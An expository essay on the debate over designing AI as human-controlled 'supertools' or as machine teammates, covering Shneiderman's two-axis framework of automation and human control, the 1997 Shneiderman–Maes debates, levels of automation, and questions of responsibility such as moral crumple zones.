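# The case for building AI as supertools rather than machine teammates

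## Tools, teammates and the background to the dispute

Researchers who study how people work with computers have long disagreed about what an automated system should be to its user. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, holds that designers should build artificial intelligence as a tool, with a person directing it and remaining responsible for the result, however much of the work it does. He calls such a system a supertool. Other researchers think that some systems work better as machine teammates, with a role of their own in a shared task. Many of them work in human-autonomy teaming, a field that studies people and autonomous systems working interdependently toward a common goal. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects much of practical design.

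Suppose two companies use the same software to draft a department's budget. In one, the finance manager enters last year's figures and a spending target, then sends the draft to her superiors as her own work. In the other, the software has a name and a box on the organisation chart, just below the finance manager's, and she receives a draft each quarter and approves it. The two drafts are identical, including their errors. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this case in an experiment on managers, reported in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*.

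Calling AI a tool or a teammate may change who checks its work. A manager who sees a draft as a tool's output treats it as her own work, like a spreadsheet total, and expects to verify it before signing off. If she sees it as a subordinate's work, the subordinate seems to share the duty to get it right. But Wiles and colleagues point out that a company can retrain, discipline or dismiss a person, and can do nothing comparable to software. They call the result an "accountability wedge", in which people may blame the system even though only people can answer for it. One manager told them that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review, even though the fault lay with the technology and not the human.

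Workers can also be held accountable for AI decisions they had no authority over. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, and found workplaces where AI made consequential decisions that workers then had to explain to the people affected.

The designer's job differs too. A tool needs ways to enter assumptions, trace a figure to its source and undo a change, while a colleague needs a shared inbox, permissions and rules for when the software acts unprompted. Wiles and colleagues sketch a colleague of this sort, called Heath Ledger, for paying invoices. It matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and requests missing documents by itself, but it cannot release a payment until a manager signs. They note that the underlying technology is often the same as that of an ordinary AI agent, a system, usually built on a language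 model, that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions with software or devices. Of the 1,261 managers they surveyed, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate.

### Symbiosis and augmentation

Both descriptions are older than the personal computer. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, modelled the partnership between people and computers on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which need each other. He contrasted this with the "mechanically extended man", who supplied all the initiative while machines lengthened his arm or sharpened his eye, and with the large automated systems of his day, where people mainly did whatever engineers had failed to automate. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

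Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957, which he admitted was an inadequate sample. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. In one case he took several hours to convert the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see what they meant. Machines could do that kind of work, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare events that no program covered. He was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking, and allowed that the productive interim might last 10 years or 500.

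Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, started from the person. To augment someone's intellect was to raise their capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purposes and solve it. People already extend themselves, he argued, through four "augmentation means":

- artifacts, which are physical objects for handling materials or symbols, computers among them
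- language, which covers the concepts and symbols a person thinks with
- methodology, or the procedures by which a person organises work on a problem
- training, which brings a person's skill with the other three up to a useful level

Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person working with artifacts, language and methods, because he expected a gain in any one part to lead to gains in the others. He illustrated this with an architect working at a screen three feet across. The architect enters floor slabs and concrete walls, moves the building about five feet, and checks whether sunlight reflected off the windows will blind drivers. The computer calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

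Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the teammate idea to Licklider and the tool idea to Engelbart. This is useful as a rough map, but it simplifies both writers. Tong describes Licklider's partnership as co-equal, but Licklider reserved goals, criteria and evaluation for people and gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Engelbart, for his part, compared the architect's computer to a human worker, calling it a "clerk".

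### The debates of 1997

By the late 1990s the World Wide Web had brought computers to people with no training in them, and whether users or software should take the initiative had become a practical question. Shneiderman debated it publicly with Pattie Maes, who ran the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, in January 1997 at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and again in March at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

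Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. In such an interface the user points at visible objects, acts on them in quick, reversible steps and sees the effect within a tenth of a second. One of his demonstrations plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity, with sliders to filter them. Another showed how long officials took to decide on the treatment of 4,700 young offenders. Yellow lines in that plot, which his team suspected were a bug, turned out to be drug arrests, all from one county and one day. He thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every pattern that a person can see at a glance.

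Maes doubted that sliders would scale. The Web was too disordered and changed too fast for anyone to lay it out on a screen. People also had more and more to keep track of, and overloaded people delegate. Her software agents learned a user's habits, kept running while the user did other things, and made suggestions unprompted. One set of agents, called Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell an agent to ask $12, to accept no less than $9, and to hold out until two months were nearly up. Maes compared delegating to an agent to hiring a mechanic, and said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

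Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than their debate's billing suggested. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and cannot replace it, that the most successful ones were nearly invisible, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its user, provided that the adaptation is hidden and the controls stay predictable, as when a car engine adjusts itself while the pedal does what the driver expects. Maes also observed that they had been studying different problems. Shneiderman's users were professionals with well-organised data, while hers were casual users of the Web, for whom a bad suggestion did little harm. She had picked such uses deliberately because she thought it very hard to build agents that are always right.

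Shneiderman and Maes disagreed more sharply about responsibility. Shneiderman held that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermines it, and said he could produce many press articles that treated the computer as the responsible party. Maes replied that people should take responsibility for their agents, but she could not see why the problem was specific to agents. Her written statement for the March debate fits a little awkwardly with that reply. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) sets out both positions, and in hers Maes looks forward to a cooperative process in place of complete control and of "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes".

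At that debate Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and almost all the pictures came out unusable. The camera focused on a small area at the centre of the frame, but Wexelblat did not know this and had left that area on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman later assigned some of the blame to himself for poor instruction, some to Wexelblat as the user, and perhaps some to the manufacturer for a design without proper feedback, but none to the camera.

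Other researchers looked for a middle way. *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* and *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* both started from the debates and proposed mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the software may take the next step, depending on which is better placed. Shneiderman continued to argue his own case in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. Looking back on the exchange with Maes, he granted that both views have value but called it dangerous to start design from machine autonomy. He expected the future to lie with supertools and "active appliances", devices such as a dishwasher or a pacemaker that run a task by themselves once a person has set them.

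### Automation, autonomy and trust

Automation means that a machine carries out a task, or part of one, that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is the extent to which a system decides what to do next without a person's direction, including in situations its designers did not specify. A payroll program that runs every month is highly automated but has almost no autonomy. An agent told to bring a budget under a limit has some autonomy, because it chooses what to cut.

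The best-known scale for dividing work between person and machine comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated vehicles and mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation, from full human control to full machine control. In the version that later researchers usually cite, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion. At level ten, it decides everything and acts without regard to the person. For example, budget software at level five files a draft only when the manager clicks a button, while at level six it files the draft at 5 p.m. unless she stops it, even if she is on holiday.

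A single automation level seldom describes a whole system. Heath Ledger, the invoice agent, requests missing documents by itself but waits for a signature before paying. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) rated four stages of a task separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On their scheme, the invoice agent would score high for gathering and analysis and much lower for the decision to pay. They also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them. Shneiderman also objects that the ten levels make every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. His own two-dimensional framework treats automation and human control as separate quantities.

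Much of this research concerns supervisory control, in which a machine can run by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person gives it instructions, watches it, and steps in to redirect it or take over. One example is an experimental robot arm at MIT in the late 1970s. To have it remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded the position and entered a short program to grip, turn by 180 degrees and pull. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm released it, went back and turned again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the arm could put it in a box. After saving the program, the operator could run the whole job with one button and return the arm to manual control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

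Such an arrangement works only if the person relies on the machine about as much as its reliability warrants. People can rely on it too little. In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman cited cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could help them. Overtrust is the opposite error, relying on a system too much. It often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The finance manager may overlook a missing supplier because the software raised no warning, or cut a budget line on its recommendation even though a contract on her desk shows that the money is already committed.

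### What makes a team

Organisational researchers generally reserve the word "team" for people who have distinct roles, depend on one another's work and pursue a common goal. Groom and Nass applied a more demanding standard in 2007, when they argued that machines cannot serve as teammates. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, sets out their six requirements: teammates share a common goal, share mental models (roughly, their working pictures of the task and of each other), know and fulfil their roles, put the group's needs before their own, regard their interdependence as a good thing, and trust one another. Groom and Nass thought machines fell short mainly because they lacked robust mental models and had little self-awareness.

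Other researchers in McCarthy's review require only that a system make decisions or act within its own domain, handle problems it has not met before, and be able to coordinate and cooperate. Budget software built on a current AI agent could plausibly meet this shorter list of requirements, but the longer list requires the software to have needs that it could put second to the group's. It is hard to say what evidence would settle whether it has such needs.

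McCarthy finds three positions in the field. Shneiderman and his allies hold that AI systems are tools, and that people should control them and be responsible for them. McCarthy reports that this is a minority view. Researchers in human-autonomy teaming hold that, as systems become more capable, designers should treat them as teammates and learn from teams of people, or of people and working animals. Proponents of joint cognitive systems, an approach that dates from the 1980s, use neither term and treat people and machines as one unit, which they judge by how well it keeps control of its situation.

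## Shneiderman's framework: high human control with high automation

Shneiderman's case for tools depends on the claim that designers can build machines that do most of the work in a task and still leave a person in control of it, so adding automation need not reduce the user's control. He presented this claim as a chart with two axes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and developed it further in a 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*.

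### Two axes in place of one scale

Shneiderman means his chart to replace Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, on which more automation always means less human control. He once taught the subject their way. His slides for a 2021 talk show that his textbook *Designing the User Interface* went from "balancing" automation and human control in the 1986 edition to "ensuring human control while increasing automation" by the 2016 edition.

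The Society of Automotive Engineers has a similar scale for cars, with six levels from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Shneiderman thinks this repeats the mistake. His complaint has some support. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board called them attractive but unproductive as a basis for planning development. Shneiderman is less fair to the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues. He reads it as a refinement that still has full automation as its goal, but it also accommodates designs like the invoice agent, which come close to what he wants.

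Shneiderman's chart has computer automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical axis, each running from low to high. He gives no formula for either. Roughly, automation is how much of the task the machine carries out, and control is how far people can steer the machine towards the results they want. He says people need comprehensible, predictable and controllable designs to do this.

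| Human control | Automation | What belongs there | Shneiderman's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Complex or poorly understood tasks in varying conditions | Digital camera, elevator |
| Low | High | Tasks too fast for a person to step in, and some predictable routine ones | Airbag, pacemaker, automatic transmission |
| High | Low | Activities that people want to master for their own sake | Bicycle, piano, baking |
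| Low | Low | Simple devices, some of them deadly | Clock, mousetrap, land mine |

The usual target is high human control with high automation, which Shneiderman associates with systems that are "reliable, safe and trustworthy". For him, these qualities depend on the organisations around a product at least as much as on the product. Reliability comes from engineering practices such as audit trails, benchmark tests and continuous review of the data. Safety comes from management, such as leaders who invite reports of problems and boards that review near misses. Trustworthiness comes from independent oversight by regulators, auditors, insurers and standards bodies. He prefers "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it.

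Being in the high-high corner of the chart therefore isn't enough for a product to fit the description, and some products outside that corner can fit it too. Shneiderman says the corner is often, but not always, the right goal. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, so its makers must rely on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of its performance in use. Someone learning the piano usually doesn't want a machine to play the difficult bars.

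The phone camera is Shneiderman's standard example of a supertool and of high control with high automation. The screen previews the picture and updates as the user moves or zooms. The camera sets the aperture and focus, compensates for shaking hands and adjusts to a wide range of light. The user chooses the framing and the moment, can leave the flash on automatic or override it, and can crop or brighten the picture afterwards. If the camera focuses on a bush in front of her friend, she can see the mistake and tap on her friend's face. A good result still depends on the user knowing how the focus works, as it did with Wexelblat's camera at the 1997 debate, and Shneiderman credits this correction to "knowledgeable users".

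He generalises from such products to a set of design rules that he calls the Prometheus Principles, after the Greek god who gave people fire. They extend direct manipulation to automated machines and require consistent interfaces that acknowledge each action, show progress and report completion. An elevator meets most of these requirements with very little equipment. The button lights up when pressed, a display shows the current floor, and a tone sounds as the doors open. Passengers can't control how the software positions several elevators for the morning rush, and probably don't want to. Firefighters and moving crews need more control, so they have overrides.

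### Four ways to give pain relief

Shneiderman illustrates all four quadrants with one example, pain relief for patients who have had surgery, have severe cancer or are in a hospice.

A morphine drip bag has low automation and low human control. It delivers a fixed amount of the drug regularly, whether the patient is in severe pain or asleep, and neither she nor the device adjusts the dose.

An automatic dispenser is much more automated but still gives the patient little control. The machine selects each dose, which can vary with the time of day, her activity and readings from body sensors. Shneiderman points out that these sensors do not measure how much pain she feels, so the machine selects doses without the information that matters most to her.

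A patient-guided dispenser releases pain medication when the patient squeezes a trigger. Hospitals call this patient-controlled analgesia. Because the patient controls the size, frequency and total of her doses, she could overdose, so the device needs an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action under set conditions. Typically, the trigger stops working for six to ten minutes after each dose, and the device also limits the total over one to four hours. Shneiderman counts this as high control with low automation. He says good design and management make such devices safe and effective, although there are dangers and problems with young and old patients.

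His preferred design is a patient-guided system that clinicians monitor. It keeps the trigger and adds automation. Sensors and machine learning fit the dose to the patient and her disease, and prevent an overdose. She can get an explanation of how the device works and why it limits the drug. Staff in a hospital control room watch hundreds of these devices at once, deal with power failures, review the audit trails and collect data for the next version.

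Because Shneiderman's chart treats human control as a separate axis from automation, a designer can improve the patient-guided dispenser without removing the trigger. The trigger is worth keeping because it provides information about pain that no sensor supplies. A designer who thinks only in levels of automation would be inclined to remove it, since a machine that selects every dose is higher on that scale.

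But in this example, Shneiderman's vertical axis combines the patient's control with the staff's. On the simpler dispenser, a squeeze outside the lockout period releases the dose the patient expects. On the monitored system, software may give her less than she expects, for reasons she can read about but can't check, and clinicians she has never met can review what she took. The patient and staff together probably have more control than before, but the patient alone may have less. The distinction may not matter in a hospital, since everyone wants the patient comfortable and alive. It would matter more in a workplace, where giving a manager more control over an automated system can mean giving less to the people who work with it.

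### Too much automation and too much control

Shneiderman marks two danger zones on the chart, a strip along the right-hand edge for excessive automation and one along the top for excessive human control.

Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS system could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. By his account, the designers believed the system could not fail, so the user manual did not describe it and the pilots had no training in switching to manual override. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, reports that the two crashes killed 346 people.

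The MCAS case supports the two-axis chart better than it supports the label "excessive automation". MCAS did one narrow job, far less than an ordinary autopilot does. Besides a second sensor, the remedy was for pilots to know about the system and practise overriding it. Boeing could have provided that knowledge and practice without reducing automation, which would have moved the design up the chart, towards more human control.

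Shneiderman also cites a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated it and warned against introducing automation "because we can" without enough thought for the human side. Shneiderman criticizes Tesla for letting drivers ignore the car's warnings to watch the road and for the name Autopilot, which suggested more capability than the car had. The name may affect how closely drivers pay attention, although it is marketing and fits on neither axis.

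Human control is excessive when a design lets people make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman considers such mistakes failures of design, and his usual remedy is an interlock. A pilot can engage a jet's reverse thrusters only when a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground. Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test, and train control systems stop drivers from taking curves too fast. A self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600 degrees Fahrenheit. In software, range checks do the same job by rejecting inputs outside set limits. Interlocks can be overdone, and Shneiderman complains of cars that lock their doors too often.

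The later *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) draws the danger zones more widely than Shneiderman does. It defines over-automation as high automation with low human control, and over-control as high human control with low automation. Taken literally, those definitions would put the airbag in the same category as MCAS, and the piano in the same category as a train with no speed limiter. Shneiderman avoids this by keeping his danger zones to the edges of the chart. But the chart doesn't show where an edge begins, so a designer has to judge each product by what happens when it fails.

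### Four pairs of metaphors

The chart can help a designer compare products, but it is less useful for imagining a new one. Shneiderman offers four pairs of metaphors for that purpose, based on a distinction between two goals of AI research. The science goal is to understand and reproduce human abilities, such as seeing, walking, conversing and reasoning. The innovation goal is to make products and services that people find useful. Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his work, calls both goals valuable. He thinks designers go wrong when they apply lessons from the science goal to products and assume that a useful machine should resemble a person.

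The first pair is the intelligent agent and the supertool. Researchers who build intelligent agents want software that thinks like a person, while those who build supertools want powerful automation that extends what the user can do. Besides the camera, Shneiderman's examples of supertools include spelling correction, navigation apps and the Bloomberg Terminal, a workstation for financial professionals. The navigation app shows how he would combine the two goals. Machine learning, a product of AI research, generates possible routes from traffic conditions, but the user sets the destination and chooses the route, perhaps a slower one that is more scenic. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) describes the same approach in recommender systems, where users could choose music with sliders or narrow a search in an online shop with checkboxes.

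Shneiderman pairs the teammate with the tele-bot, his word for a robot or device that a person operates or directs from a distance. Researchers who pursue the teammate goal want to build a partner, often a robot, that behaves as much as possible like a cooperative human. Tele-bots are meant to give people reach and dexterity where they cannot go or cannot work precisely enough, as the da Vinci surgical robot does. His combined design uses advanced algorithms, large databases and sensors better than human senses, but leaves high-level and sensitive decisions to people. A Mars rover, for example, steers around obstacles by itself while controllers on Earth decide where it should explore. Shneiderman is least willing to compromise on this pair, mainly because he thinks the word "teammate" obscures who is responsible.

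Assured autonomy is the goal of building systems that people can rely on to act without human intervention. Shneiderman pairs it with the control center, where people supervise highly automated processes. *Assured Autonomy and Control Centers* (2022), a chapter of his book, recommends using algorithms from autonomy research to automate heavily, within an interface designed for human oversight. Air traffic control centers already work this way. Their operators clearly understand what the machines will do next, and Shneiderman thinks they value this predictability highly. His design also includes an audit trail so that people can trace the steps that led to an error.

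The last pair is the social robot and the active appliance. Researchers in social robotics want machines that look like people and respond to their emotions. An active appliance only has to meet a need, so its shape can follow from its job, as with a cash machine, which looks nothing like a bank teller. Shneiderman's examples also include dishwashers, rice cookers, thermostats and, in slides for an October 2021 talk, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The Next Web cites Boston Dynamics as an example of combining the two goals. The company has spent heavily on humanoid robots, but its commercial product Stretch, which moves boxes and crates, doesn't look like a human worker.

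Shneiderman's slides also present pacemakers as active appliances, which fits a little awkwardly with his chart, where they have low human control. A patient does not choose settings for each heartbeat. So not all active appliances combine high human control with high automation, and the metaphors do not correspond neatly to the quadrants.

Shneiderman's preference for appliances can also lead him to accept less automation. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he considered a home robot that would clear an older person's table and carry the plates to the dishwasher. He thought this would erode the person's agency, and suggested a small dishwasher in or beside the table so that she could slide the plates in herself. The robot would automate more of the chore, but he values keeping her active more. If she could no longer lift a plate, though, the robot might give her control over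 her meals.

In each pair, Shneiderman asks designers to use the results of the science goal. However, *Book Review* (2022), a chapter-by-chapter review of the book from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), finds that he prefers one half of every pair. In a second paper from 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas*, he argues for replacing the language and imagery of intelligent autonomous teammates with that of "tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices". In practice, his combinations take algorithms from the science goal and almost everything the user sees from the innovation goal. A researcher who studies human-like robots could accept this as a division of labour, but someone who thinks a human-like partner would be the better product would not see it as much of a compromise.

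### Whether control and automation are independent

Cameras and thermostats show that a product can have both high automation and high human control. The claim that the two are independent is stronger, because it means a designer could automate any task further without reducing human control. Shneiderman supports his framework with examples of products, not experiments, and these products combine control with automation in two different ways.

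Some automation gives a person finer control over the thing it automates. A programmable thermostat lets a homeowner have a cool bedroom at midnight and a warm kitchen at seven, which would be hard to manage by tending a boiler. Cruise control lets a driver hold a chosen speed more steadily, and a surgical robot lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs. These are the best cases for Shneiderman because automation and control rise together, which the ten levels of automation cannot represent.

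Other products divide the work between the user and the machine. The photographer composes the picture and the camera focuses it. In his 2022 article, Shneiderman breaks driving down in the same way: people mostly select the route, while the car can do most of the parking and, in some circumstances, keep to its lane entirely by itself. The car as a whole may score high on both human control and automation, but the designer still has to decide how much of each task to give to the driver and how much to the car. This is a sensible way to design a car, and it is consistent with a trade-off between control and automation within each task.

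The trade-off is hardest to avoid where decisions are very fast or very numerous. Shneiderman accepts that airbags and implanted defibrillators leave no time for a person to intervene. Large numbers of decisions can also make human review impractical, even when each decision is slow. If 300 patients with pain-relief devices each squeezed the trigger four times an hour, the control room would receive 1,200 requests an hour, or one every three seconds. A clinician who had to approve every request would soon stop reading them before approving them. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that control depends heavily on context and that manufacturing may require high automation with low human control.

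Shneiderman answers that people can control a machine's settings, limits and overrides without controlling each of its actions. He describes this partly in terms of "time frames of control". In an aircraft, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, while pilots fly the plane from minute to minute. Ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans from hour to hour, and the managers use engine records to decide on maintenance from week to week. Nobody approves each engine adjustment, but people control how the engines perform over any period long enough for them to act. Clinicians in the hospital could likewise set the lockout time and dose limit in advance, then review only unusual cases.

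The division of work between person and machine can also change as a device improves. Early automatic transmissions performed poorly, and it took several decades before they were generally better than drivers at changing gear. Even now, drivers can take over on steep hills or icy roads. People can also exercise control after the event. High-frequency trading algorithms have lost billions of dollars within minutes, too quickly for anyone to veto the trades, but Shneiderman notes that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage, a remedy that is not available for an overdose.

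This is a good answer for many products, but it uses "control" in a different sense from the ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes who makes a particular decision. If the machine decides without asking, the person hasn't made that decision, however well the system is designed. Shneiderman is concerned with people's influence over the outcome as a whole, which can grow even as they give up thousands of small decisions. The two views are compatible. A hospital could place each dose at level seven, where the computer acts and then informs the human, and still give its clinicians a great deal of control over pain relief.

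The quality of control over settings and limits therefore matters more than its existence. The limits have to cover the dangerous cases, and the person has to know roughly what the machine will do within them. An override is useful only if the person can recognise the need for it and use it before the harm becomes irreversible. The 737 MAX had a manual override, but it was of little use to pilots who had no training in it, so a designer who counts such a feature as high human control could be badly wrong.

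Shneiderman concedes that there is a trade-off between automation and human control in the case of interlocks, which prevent excessive human control by taking options away from people. He considers cars that could not go more than 20 miles per hour above the speed limit. He says this would save many lives but would also slow down a parent racing to bring an injured child to the hospital. He asks whether his readers would buy such a car and leaves the question open.

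Over time, people who seldom have to act become less vigilant and their skills fade, so they may be unable to take over when the automation fails, even though the controls are still there. In 2020 Shneiderman listed both problems among the difficult questions that remained. Two years later he suggested that AI could help by alerting drivers, equipment operators and medical staff and giving them immediate feedback on their performance. That may keep people attentive, but it does less to maintain skills they no longer practise. If high automation makes people less able to exercise control, the two are linked even in a product whose interface offers high levels of both.

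The HFES review interprets the framework in a way that allows for these links. It takes the goal to be the most automation that still permits the highest level of human supervisory control. A designer would add automation until supervision began to suffer, and then stop or improve the interface. This is a weaker claim than that control and automation are fully independent, and it fits Shneiderman's examples better. It also puts him close to human factors researchers, who the reviewer says have been making many of his points for 40 years.

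Nobody can properly test whether control and automation are independent without a way to measure control, and Shneiderman called in 2020 for objective measures of both control and autonomy. Until such measures exist, a product's position on the chart depends on judgement. Shneiderman rates elevators high on human control, even though a passenger chooses only a floor. Yet he judged that the self-driving cars of 2020 had inadequate human control, although their passengers choose a destination. A shaft is a much more standard setting than a road, and elevators have triply redundant safety systems to prevent falls. These are good reasons to trust an elevator more than a self-driving car, but they do not show that an elevator passenger has more control.

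## The charges against the word teammate, and the replies

A system's place on Shneiderman's chart depends on how it works, whatever its makers call it. But he also objects to calling machines "teammates", which he thinks misplaces responsibility, invites overtrust and hides design choices. The word is now common in business. Hoffa (2026), in *Teammate or tool?*, reports that companies such as Asana and Microsoft already present their AI agents as teammates.

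In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2022 book, Shneiderman aims the objection mainly at designers. He objects to companies using a human colleague as the model for their software, but says that users "should feel fine" about describing their computers as teammates.

### Who answers for the machine

The charge of misplaced responsibility has three premises:

1. People expect a teammate to answer for its share of the work.
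2. A machine cannot answer for anything, because nobody can punish it, sue it or hold it to a promise.
3. People who think of a machine as a teammate give it some of the responsibility that a human in the same role would have.

If all three are true, part of the responsibility goes to a team member that cannot bear it, so in practice nobody bears that part.

The charge that machines cannot answer for their work is hard to dispute. Shneiderman says that computers are not legally or morally responsible participants in any legal system, and he expects this to stay true. He quotes Margaret Boden, who studied creativity and AI at the University of Sussex: "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." A legislature could in principle make software liable, as it does companies, but a person or company would still have to pay the damages.

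Shneiderman's support for the psychological claim that the word "teammate" shifts responsibility is mostly indirect. He points out that the US Air Force renamed its drones from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" vehicles to make clear who was responsible. Many of the pilots work from a base in Nevada, on missions that often kill people far away, and they suffer psychological trauma much as pilots in war zones do. The renaming shows that the Air Force thought the name mattered, but not that the new name changed how responsible anyone felt. The pilots had a chain of command above them under either name.

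People do not always make the mistake that Shneiderman fears. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) asked participants to help design an AI that would mediate between students from different disciplines. One thought the AI's advice would carry little authority because the AI could not take responsibility for it. Another expected deadlocked teammates to dismiss its judgement as "not understanding the situation". These participants wanted the AI to play several roles in the team, including challenger, but this does not seem to have persuaded them that it could take responsibility for what it said.

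Xu and Gao (2024), who favour the word, reply more directly in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming* that members of a team need not be equal in agency, capability, responsibility or authority. People on human teams seldom are. Xu and Gao would have people lead every human-AI team and keep ultimate authority over it.

Herrmann's *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical factory that works this way. A maintenance system joins the staff meeting, justifies a warning it has issued, proposes solutions and discusses the options. The staff negotiate which tasks to give it, such as setting the repair date or choosing the repair crew. People still make the final decision and are responsible for it.

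This reply shows that "teammate" does not have to mean "equal", but Shneiderman's charge does not depend on equality. The most junior nurse on a surgical team has little authority, but she is still responsible if she gives the wrong drug. If a machine can bear no responsibility, it cannot take on even a junior member's share.

A better reply compares machines to working dogs. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion in an online forum for human factors specialists, mentions search-and-rescue teams as a common example of teamwork with a partner that lacks human abilities. A handler may call her dog a partner, but nobody holds the dog responsible for missing a survivor. So the word need not shift responsibility when everyone already knows who has it. But people have had thousands of years to learn this about dogs, and dogs, unlike some AI systems, can't write fluent defenses of their decisions.

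Part of the trouble is that "responsibility" has two meanings. A car can be responsible for steering, in the sense that keeping to its lane is its job, but it cannot be answerable for a crash. Xu and Gao do not distinguish between these meanings. In their proposals for automated driving, they recommend "shared responsibilities between driver and AV" (autonomous vehicle). They probably mean the jobs, since they also make the human the leader of the team, but a driver could reasonably take them to mean liability.

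The handbook chapter *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* contains a similar slip. It says that accountability must never shift to the AI, but then asks designers to attribute responsibility clearly "among human and AI agents". Both works firmly support human control. If even they blur the two meanings, a busy manager is likely to do so too. This is better evidence for Shneiderman's charge than the renaming of the drones.

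### When the operator takes the blame

Calling the machine a tool also carries a risk, because it makes the user responsible by default, even if the user had very little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

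One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not deliver more because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed this.

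The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. With many alarms going off, they concluded there was too much water in the system and switched off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

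Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems, but still wrote that it would have been a minor incident without "human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes. She objects that attention stayed on them rather than on the designers of the control room, the managers who had valves tested in a way that saved time and money, and the regulators who tolerated it.

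The reactor was a highly automated plant that people supervised from a control room, as Shneiderman recommends, and nobody had called it a teammate. Its operators still took the blame for conditions they could not see. Shneiderman would no doubt answer that it was a bad control room, and by his own design rules he would be right, since an operator who cannot tell how much water is in the system does not have high control over it. He is also willing to blame designers, as he was when his camera ruined the photographs of the 1997 debate. But this answer depends on the quality of the displays and the conduct of the managers, and the word "tool" did not ensure that either was good.

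Elish's argument does not justify the word "teammate", however. In *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a summary of her work for a robotics law conference, she is equally wary of the claims that robots will work alongside people and that a "human in the loop" can always overrule them. These claims suggest smooth cooperation, but in practice it is often unclear who controls what. Her 2019 article opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car was supposed to drive itself, but it was the safety driver at the wheel who faced possible criminal charges.

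Similarly, if an AI were placed on an organisation chart, its manager could be blamed for its mistakes because she had approved the work, even if she had little chance to check it.

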